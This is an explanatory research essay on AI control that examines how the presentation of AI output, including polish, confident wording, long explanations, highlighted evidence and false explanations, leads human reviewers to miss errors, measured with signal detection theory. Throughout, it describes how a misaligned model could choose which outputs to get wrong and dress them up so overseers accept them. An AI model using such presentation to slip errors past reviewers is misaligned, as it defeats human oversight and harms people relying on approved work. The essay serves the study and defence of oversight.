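# How the presentation of AI output can lead human reviewers to miss errors

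## The threat and how to measure it

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can use an AI model safely even if the model works against them. Other safety work tries to give models good aims, and control research plans for the case where that fails. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) starts by treating certain AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) as untrusted and assuming, as a precaution, that they have some hostile objective. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as ASIS International quotes it, has a similar definition that also includes conflict with society's intentions.

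Much of control consists of checking what a model produces, and software does a good deal of the checking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several automated layers, including a model that reviews and an agent that investigates, followed by a human response. People stay involved because the checking models that a company can best trust tend to be weaker than the model under suspicion and may not understand what they read, while a stronger checker might have the same fault it is supposed to find. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and they call human involvement essential. So at some point a person, called the reviewer or overseer, reads an output and accepts, corrects or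 rejects it.

A misaligned model would gain a good deal if a reviewer accepted an error in its work, because faulty code would go into use or someone would base a decision on a false test result. Google DeepMind's roadmap mentions tampering with oversight systems and sabotaging a company's work as things a strategic, misaligned model could attempt from inside the company. The reviewer's approval also gives colleagues who later handle the work less reason to check it again, whereas a rejected error may start an investigation. Such a model would therefore benefit from anything that made reviewers more likely to accept its work without making the work better, and the way an output looks and reads is an obvious candidate.

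### Presentation and content

Suppose a model tests 400 valves, finds that 36 leak, and concludes that the leak rate is 4%, which is under the buyer's limit of 5%. The true rate is 9%. Rough notes might read "400 tested, 36 leak, so 4%, ok". A polished report might put the same counts in a neat table under a heading and a short summary, followed by a well-written sentence saying that the leak rate of 4% is within the limit. Both versions make the same false claim from the same evidence, and a reviewer who divides 36 by 400 will catch the mistake in either. They differ only in presentation, which is everything about an output that can change while its claims and evidence stay the same, such as layout, length, tone, order and timing.

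If more reviewers pass the report than the notes, the polish has influenced their judgment when it should not have. This might happen because reviewers are used to treating polish as a sign of care. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research done largely by AI agents, says that polished writing used to suggest that an author had spent time on the work, while a rough draft showed a lack of effort. Judging work by its polish was then a reasonable shortcut. Text from AI agents is fluent and professionally formatted by default, so polish no longer separates careful work from careless work, though reviewers may still rely on it out of habit.

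Fabricated evidence is a problem of content rather than presentation, however good it looks. If the report on the valves also describes a second test that never took place, and shows its results in an attractive chart, the reviewer has a false reason to believe the conclusion, and dividing 36 by 400 is no longer enough to check it. Retyping the chart as a plain list of numbers would not remove the fabrication, and the reviewer could find it only by checking the test records. Mixing the two problems would spoil any experiment on presentation, because reviewers who accept a conclusion based on evidence they cannot check may be reasoning well.

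Presentation is not always easy to separate from content. Tone counts as presentation, but "certainly" and "probably" arguably make different claims, and a longer version of an answer nearly always says something the shorter one did not. Experiments on wording and length therefore cannot fully isolate the effect of presentation.

### What the threat needs

A model can get output past reviewers through presentation only if three conditions hold at once. Reviewers must judge the same content differently when its presentation changes. The model must be able to cause that change in judgment. And its training or its own aims must lead it to do so.

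The richest evidence is about the reviewers, including experiments on readers of a polished proposal and on people faced with confident wording, long explanations or highlighted evidence. Teachers and doctors checking flawed work show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against available evidence. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row, makes timing relevant too. Phishing research offers a parallel from outside AI, with the advantage that the sender of the message actually intends harm.

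Models can easily polish their output, which partly settles whether they can sway reviewers through presentation. Millions of votes on chatbot answers provide evidence of how much length and formatting influence the public. The proposal to put outputs into a plain, fixed format before review would limit this influence by removing the model's control over layout, without requiring reviewers to change.

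Training could lead a model to win over reviewers without any hostile intent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that look right, training will reinforce whatever made those answers look right, and an experiment on training with human approval tests this directly. There is much less evidence that models do this to pursue aims of their own. Google DeepMind's July 2026 roadmap describes current models as neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, with no separate figure for attempts to win over a reviewer.

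### Two ways to miss an error

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. Some papers call the miss rate the false positive rate, because they count an acceptance as the positive result.

These two rates depend on two properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, however strict the reviewer is. Leniency is how readily the reviewer accepts outputs, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, provides the tools for separating the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who oversee AI.

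The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is, and that this impression varies from one output to the next. Plotted on a scale, the impressions from correct outputs form a bell curve, and those from wrong outputs form a second, overlapping bell curve further up. The reviewer sets a threshold on the scale and flags whatever falls above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that when d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Leniency is the position of the threshold, called the criterion and written c.

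Nobody can see these curves, but the two flagging rates are enough to work them out. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs flagged) − z(share of right outputs flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong outputs flagged) + z(share of right outputs flagged)]

To see why this works, we can measure positions from the midpoint between the curves. The wrong outputs are then centred at d′/2, the right ones at −d′/2, and the line is at c. The first z is d′/2 − c and the second is −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first cancels c and leaves d′, while adding them cancels d′ and leaves −2c. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. However, the sign depends on what a study counts as a detection. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how people use AI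 recommendations, a negative value indicates a readiness to accept.

For example, a reviewer who flags 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones has z values of 0.25 and −0.84, so sensitivity (d′) is 1.09 and leniency (c) is 0.29. If a layout change leads the same reviewer to flag 40% of wrong outputs and 9% of right ones, the z values become −0.25 and −1.34. Sensitivity is still about 1.09, but leniency has risen to 0.80. The reviewer distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones as well as before but is more willing to accept both.

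The last row of the table shows another way in which the same rise in missed errors could have come about.

| Case | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Miss rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Leniency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old layout | 60% | 20% | 40% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| New layout, reviewer more lenient | 40% | 9% | 60% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| New layout, reviewer less able to tell | 40% | 37% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.29 |

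A study that reported only missed errors would show the same result for both new layouts, a rise from 40% to 60%, even though the reviewer in the last row performs close to chance. The two problems also need different remedies. A reviewer who has grown lenient may need only a reminder of how common errors are or how much harm a missed one can do. If the layout has made right and wrong output harder to tell apart, stricter instructions will mostly add false alarms, and the reviewer needs a clearer view of the evidence or more time with it.

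Overall accuracy is no better a guide. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Under the old layout, the reviewer accepts 20 of those and wrongly flags 190 good ones, for an accuracy of 79%. Under the new layout, the reviewer is more lenient, accepting 30 wrong outputs and wrongly flagging about 86 good ones. Accuracy rises to 88%, even though the reviewer misses 50% more errors. *Beyond AI advice* describes how taking more of an AI's advice tends to raise accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. Leniency towards a model that is nearly always right is sensible if its errors fall at random, but a misaligned model could be nearly always right and choose which outputs to get wrong.

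*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone, but accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion, so expertise did not protect against the shift. The experiment does not strictly test presentation, because a recommendation adds content.

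*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to one, though its reviewers were AI models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one, and they could always see a customer review that exposed the breach. The experiment kept the recommendation and evidence fixed and varied only the attached account of how the assistant had checked its work. When the customer reviews had no label linking them to a restaurant, a detailed account raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity did not fall. The models had become stricter, which is the opposite of the effect that would help a misaligned model. They caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations throughout, so a count of missed errors alone would have shown no effect. The longest account also included a false claim that the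 assistant had verified the broken criterion, which is a difference in content rather than presentation, but false alarms had reached 60% without that claim. Because the errors were in plain view, the experiment does not show how such accounts affect reviewers when an error is hard to find.

The calculation of d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, a change in leniency alone will also change d′ slightly. The calculation also fails for rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to extreme rates. A slight change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have become better or worse at telling errors from correct output.

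### Planted errors

All these measures require knowing which outputs are wrong. In everyday work, people seldom know this, because an error the reviewer misses usually leaves no record. Researchers therefore insert known errors into the material and count how many the reviewers find.

Scientific journals have long used such planted errors to test reviewers. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a history of the practice. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes a larger test in which over 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received papers with nine major planted errors each. On average they found about three. These counts leave out false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have been credited with finding all nine.

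Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into the same difficulty with AI reviewers. Of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The systems that caught more also tended to make more comments overall, and since Litvak did not measure false alarms, the results don't show how much of their lead came from better detection rather than more commenting. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with this by also running each system on clean copies of the papers, where a panel judges which flags are clearly false. However, its false positive rate is a share of all flags raised, so it can rise even when the number of false flags falls. On machine learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but the rate went up because total flags fell from 131 to 69. A false alarm rate in the sense used here needs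 the number of right outputs as its denominator.

The method has also begun to matter outside research. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing for it. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that overseers have been trained and that a stop button exists. Testing whether overseers detect wrong outputs requires an experiment, which costs far more and whose results may not apply to another workplace.

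Planted errors are useful only to the extent that they resemble the errors that matter. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the systems found nearly all of it, and we don't know how closely the final batch resembles natural mistakes. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something whose absence a careful reader should have noticed. Realistic errors are even harder to plant for AI control, because a misaligned model would choose its errors with the reviewer in mind. A test that plants only visible mistakes will overstate how reliably reviewers catch errors.

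## A polished proposal and the flaws its readers missed

In 2026 Atlassian, a company that makes software for office teams, tested whether polish makes a colleague's draft harder to review. Its research group, the Teamwork Lab, recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers, removed suspicious responses and analysed the remaining 903. Each person read a proposal to reduce employees' IT support requests, mainly by building a self-help site. The researchers had planted two flaws. The proposal had no strategy for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by site visits rather than by a fall in support requests.

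Participants were randomly split into three groups. The first read an unpolished draft of a proposal. The second read the proposal after AI polishing, which Atlassian describes as fixing grammar, adding formatting and swapping plain words for business language. The third read the polished text with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. Everyone then answered questions about the proposal and the colleague who had supposedly sent it.

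Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough one to point out the missing adoption strategy, and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. They spent 62% more time on the review and read 31% more slowly, so skimming does not explain these results. They were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised.

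The label reversed much of this effect. The share of readers who saw the polished draft as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and readers became as willing to criticise it as they were the rough draft. If "2.5 times" compares the two shares directly, about 15% of the rough draft's readers thought it highly finalised, so the label removed about 16 of the 22 percentage points that polish had added. The label did not reduce the credit readers gave the author for effort, which 69% rated as high with the label and 64% without it. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish, but does not report how many readers of the labelled version flagged each flaw.

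### Whether easy reading makes claims feel true

Polish might mislead people through processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Psychologists theorise that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, and others in fainter colours such as yellow. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to see.

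Most later research has made statements easier to process by repeating them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to show larger effects. Fluency is the dominant explanation, but the paper also describes a rival explanation, that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory and so makes a statement seem more coherent.

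Changing only a statement's colour is a cleaner test of whether ease of reading makes it seem truer, because the change adds nothing to memory. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When they combined their results with the published studies, the effect of contrast on truth judgments looked less robust than researchers had thought.

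Fluency also explains the Atlassian result poorly. If polish worked by making the proposal easy to read, people should have read it quickly, but they took longer. Some of the extra time probably came from length, because reading 31% more slowly would add only about 45% to the time needed for a text of the same length, and the total increase was 62%.

The theory concerns how easy reading feels, so slow reading does not rule it out. With AI text, that feeling can differ from measured difficulty. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and found the AI-written one easier to read about 70% of the time. Yet in *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), the AI articles scored as more complex and harder to read than the human ones. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used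 a model trained on people's eye movements to predict reading times for 496 human articles and for AI rewrites that kept the content as close as possible. The rewrites had longer and rarer words, which raised the predicted time per word, but they were concise enough that the predicted total time fell slightly. Atlassian timed real readers but did not measure how easy the text felt to them.

### Whether awkward type makes people think harder

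If smooth text makes readers careless, making it harder to read might help. The best-known evidence is *Overcoming intuition*, a 2007 paper by Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. Students who read the puzzles in small, grey italics solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in normal type.

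*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 people, the average score was 1.42 with awkward type and 1.43 with normal type. The original difference had come entirely from one puzzle, which only 4 of the 20 students in the normal-type group solved, compared with half of a larger sample of Princeton students. Four of the experiments also measured time, and people took slightly longer over awkward type (53 seconds against 50) without doing any better. Spending more time on a page evidently doesn't mean scrutinizing it more, and the example of Atlassian's readers also suggests this.

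One test by Meyer and colleagues is closer to reviewing. They asked 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The Ark was Noah's, so anyone who answered "two" had probably missed the error. Of those who saw the question in normal type, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% of those who saw it in awkward type, a difference that could easily be chance.

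The 2007 paper also reported that awkward type helped people judge logical arguments. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, did not reproduce that result. It found an effect of −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) found that awkward type made people's judgments worse. In that study, 76 students judged 64 arguments each, and the researchers measured how well the students distinguished valid from invalid arguments separately from how readily they called an argument valid. On a scale where 50% is chance, accuracy on the first measure was 74% with normal type and 64% with awkward type.

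Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) report in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* that such a font made people's choices depend less on how a problem was worded, though they found no reliable effect on four such problems. However, *Demotivated, but still attentive* found that an awkward font lowered readers' motivation without changing their comprehension or how often their minds wandered. Making AI output unpleasant to read is therefore unlikely to help reviewers find errors.

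### Whether the draft looked finished

Perceived finality, the impression that a piece of work is done, explains Atlassian's results better. A reader who thinks a proposal is ready to send has less reason to look for gaps, and may also assume that nobody wants to hear about them. The label about the draft's status supports this explanation because it changed the results without changing the polished wording or layout. If the wording had hidden the flaws or tired the readers, the label should have made little difference.

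Respect for the author's effort is a less convincing explanation. Atlassian's readers did take polish as a sign of effort, the old habit that *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* describes. But the labelled draft got the highest ratings for effort, and its readers were still as willing to criticise it as readers of the rough draft were.

The label came with a request for feedback, which weakens this argument. People may offer more criticism because they were asked for it, whatever they think of the draft's status. A group that saw the request without the label would have separated the two effects.

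It is also unclear whether polish kept readers from noticing the flaws or only from mentioning them. Willingness to give feedback fell by 18%, close to the falls of 22% and 15% in flagging the flaws. Readers may have noticed as much as before but mentioned less of it, which would be a rise in leniency rather than a loss of sensitivity. Atlassian would have needed to include rough and polished versions of the proposal without the flaws, like the clean copies in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, to tell the two apart.

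Which of these happened matters a good deal for AI control. An office worker may hold back criticism to spare a colleague's feelings, but a reviewer checking a model's output has no colleague to offend, and objecting is part of the job. If tact caused most of the drop, much of it might disappear when people review AI output, but if a finished look makes people stop searching, those reviewers could miss errors too.

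The label could then be an easy defence, but the organisation would have to add it, since nothing would lead a misaligned model to present its work as unfinished. But Atlassian's readers saw the label on a single document, and reviewers who see it on every output may stop noticing it.

The wording of such a label may matter too. In the survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described colleagues whose use of AI shifted work to the recipient. One complained of polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". A warning did not always help. Fourteen respondents resented colleagues who sent unreviewed AI text with a note asking them to verify it.

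Admitting to AI use can also hurt the sender. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 US workers rated a hypothetical colleague who disclosed AI use as ten times lazier, even though the output was identical. "Early Draft" avoids this problem because it describes the state of the work, not who or what wrote it.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

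Atlassian reports that polish made no meaningful difference to how often managers and people aged 46 or over flagged the flaws, but entry-level workers and people under 30 flagged them far less often when the proposal was polished. Atlassian attributes this to experience, which is plausible because people can learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. *Reversing the Truth Effect* found that the usual tendency to believe such statements reversed after a learning phase in which they tended to be false. Managers who have read many polished but empty proposals may have learned a similar distrust.

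The samples are too small to be sure of this. Atlassian's post gives neither error margins nor the share of readers who flagged each flaw in the rough draft. Suppose that each of the three groups had 301 people and that half of the rough draft's readers flagged the missing strategy. A 22% drop would then bring the share down to 39%, a difference of 11 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8. For the wrong measure of success, the same assumptions give a difference of 7.5 points, which is just inside that margin and so could be due to chance. An age group with 100 readers per version would have a margin of about 14 points, wide enough to hide an effect as large as the overall one. Older workers also tend to be more senior, so the results for managers and for older workers are not independent.

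Without those starting shares, the practical size of the effect is also uncertain. If half of the readers flagged the missing strategy in the rough draft, polish raised the share who missed it from 50% to 61%. If only a fifth flagged it, that share rose from 80% to 84%.

The experiment also used a single document with two flaws, and the larger drop was for the flaw that was an omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, explains why omissions are hard to catch. A reviewer can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in a text indicates what it leaves out, so finding the gap means redoing the work. The errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed were also omissions. Readers may be less likely to look for what is missing in a document that looks complete than in a rough draft. However, the experiment cannot show that polish hides omissions better than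 visible mistakes, because it tested only one of each.

The study also changed more than presentation. The polishing replaced words and probably added some, and business language can obscure a plan's logic as well as make it sound more professional. A language model then classified the readers' written answers by which flaws they had spotted, and Atlassian does not report how well its classifications agreed with those of human judges. Random classification errors would make the groups look more alike than they were, but errors that were more common for one version could create a false difference. Atlassian also sells software for the kind of teamwork it studied, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

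No independent study seems to have tested yet whether polished AI writing leads readers to miss errors. The closest independent research from 2025 and 2026 measures what readers like or how they work. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers choosing between research abstracts picked human-written ones edited by AI 45% of the time, and those written entirely by people or by AI 27–28% of the time each. Readers evidently like AI polish on human work, but the abstracts had no planted errors, so the study didn't test whether readers would miss them.

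Data from software companies suggest that reviews can become slower without becoming milder. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI coding agents, code reviews took longer, as they did at Atlassian, but they contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. These reviewers were doing their regular jobs, which may have made them more willing to object than volunteers reading a stranger's proposal. The code may also have contained more errors, so the extra comments do not show that reviewers caught a larger share of them.

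## Confident wording, long explanations and highlighted evidence

Atlassian changed several features at once in its experiment and could not count false alarms. Other researchers have changed fewer features at a time and separately recorded how people judged right and wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this for confident wording and length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in January 2025.

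### What readers can tell from an explanation

The two main experiments involved 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some people saw academic and professional multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations in the models' usual style.

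The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which readers could not see. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

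The researchers scored the confidence estimates in two ways. Calibration error measures how far confidence departs from the share of answers that are right. To calculate it, they sorted the estimates into bands, found the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. If a reader is 90% sure of each of ten answers and six are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer got the higher estimate. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

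| Model | Score | Model's internal confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

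With the usual explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this sensitivity, and if confidence in right and wrong answers follows two equally wide bell curves, d′ = √2 × z(AUC). On that assumption, GPT-3.5's internal confidence has a d′ of about 0.96, while its readers' estimates have a d′ of only 0.32. The model's internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach the readers.

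The calibration errors are harder to interpret. Readers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were too confident, but the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so wrong answers were unusually common. GPT-4o got 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. That expectation cannot explain the low AUC, because being too confident about every answer does not change which answers a reader trusts more.

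Most readers also had little besides the text to judge by. Those given multiple-choice questions also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Reviewers who know the subject should do better, although participants who rated their own knowledge highly had no significant advantage.

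### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the confidence statement.

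Readers trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted the nine-word versions least. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

The longer versions gave reasons that the briefest lacked, and it is sensible to put more trust in an answer that comes with reasons. But the models supplied reasons for their wrong answers too, and readers evidently could not use them to spot the difference. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and treated length itself as a sign of accuracy. (Length also wins votes when the public compares chatbots.)

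### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Stated confidence strongly affected readers' trust in all three models. Readers trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. If readers follow the wording this closely, accurate wording should help them.

The researchers tested this by reusing the second experiment's data, keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for answers with confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Both scores improved for all three models (last column of the table). The researchers had picked the cut-offs that gave the best results, which makes the method look better than it otherwise would. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was about 20 and AUC about 65%, still better than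 with the usual explanations.

Some hedged versions also differed in content. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. A short "not sure" explanation argued that their velocities might differ and recommended another option. A further experiment with 81 people came closer to changing only the tone, because the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure, which left less room for new arguments. Matching the wording to the models' internal confidence again improved both scores.

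Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. They recognised doubtful answers but did not know the right ones. That matters less for a reviewer, who can reject a doubtful output or pass it to a specialist without knowing the right answer.

Relying on confident wording is a weakness in AI control because the model chooses the wording. Readers trusted answers more when they included "I am sure", whether or not the model's internal confidence justified it, so a misaligned model could use confident wording for the errors it wanted people to accept. Internal confidence may be no safer as a guide, because it measures how strongly a model favours an answer, and a model that deliberately chose a wrong answer might favour it strongly.

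### Highlighted evidence

Highlighting can change how an answer looks without changing its words. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied highlighted chain of thought, a method in which a model first repeats the question with its key facts marked, then writes a step-by-step solution (a chain of thought) and marks where it uses each fact. Software turns the marks into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the solution back to the question.

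The researchers took 120 such answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a plain set by removing the marks. They asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, allowing up to two minutes per answer. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

Highlights cut the students' average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds, whereas Atlassian's readers had slowed down. With highlights, students accepted 84% of right answers, up from 79% without them, but caught only 55% of wrong answers, down from 72%. Calculated from these averages, leniency (c) rose from 0.11 to 0.45 and sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.39 to 1.14.

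The evidence for harm on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence for a benefit on right ones. Students varied a great deal, and if the paper's figures for this variation are standard deviations between students and the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error is about 13 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones. The 17-point fall on wrong answers exceeds that margin, but the 6-point gain on right answers is well within it and could be chance.

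A scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect". Students with plain answers were slower and so probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would have counted as a success on a wrong answer and a failure on a right one, which fits the pattern in the results. The paper does not give the number of timeouts.

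Some of the errors that students accepted suggest how highlights mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of a football game. The passage described three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". Readers who followed the highlights had no reason to look for the third. In another case, the model highlighted the right facts but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights correctly showed where the numbers came from but gave no evidence that the multiplication was right.

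One remedy is to show readers passages that contradict an answer as well as passages that support it. *eTracer* (2026) describes a display that puts the two side by side. This would give readers grounds to question the answer, provided that the model being checked does not choose the passages.

### Why the same cue helps with right answers and harms with wrong ones

A cue that appears equally often on right and wrong answers doesn't help people tell them apart. If it makes people more willing to accept answers, they will reject fewer right ones and accept more wrong ones. The table applies the students' results to 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

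| Verdict | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 63 | 68 |
| Right answer flagged (false alarm) | 17 | 12 |
| Wrong answer flagged | 14 | 11 |
| Wrong answer accepted (miss) | 6 | 9 |
| Correct verdicts in total | 77 | 79 |

With highlights, the reader judges two more answers correctly but misses three more errors. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 8% to 12%.

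Nguyen and colleagues calculate overall accuracy in the same way:

overall accuracy = share of right answers × accuracy on right answers + share of wrong answers × accuracy on wrong answers

Highlights raise reviewers' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points when the AI's answer is right and lower it by 17.4 points when the answer is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. The paper estimates an average gain of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions, partly because the highlighting method also makes the models' answers more accurate. The exception is SpartQA, where the models got only 59% to 72% of their highlighted answers right and estimated accuracy falls by about 2 points.

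A company that tested highlights on ordinary output would therefore probably find that they made reviewers faster and slightly more accurate, and might reasonably adopt them. The extra errors that reviewers miss when using highlights would matter most with a misaligned model, because its errors might not be random.

A cue can raise sensitivity only if it differs between right and wrong outputs. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the models' internal confidence met this condition because that confidence was higher on average for right answers. The highlights marked the facts the model used, whether it used them well or badly, so they did not differ between right and wrong outputs.

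### False explanations

Explanations can also mislead through what they claim. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the label, and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. A 2024 preprint by the same team, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, has 1,192 participants because it also includes people who judged trivia.

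A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This last comparison was unplanned, and the difference may partly arise because honest feedback confirms what people already believe more often than false feedback does, which leaves their ratings less room to change.

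The false and honest explanations differed in content. For a headline claiming that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", the honest explanation reported that the organisation had said nothing about such an event, while the false one described a bus tour to promote a campaign. The explanations did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, which makes length and style unlikely causes of the results. None of these measures directly captures how confident a text sounds. The experiment is therefore evidence about content rather than presentation.

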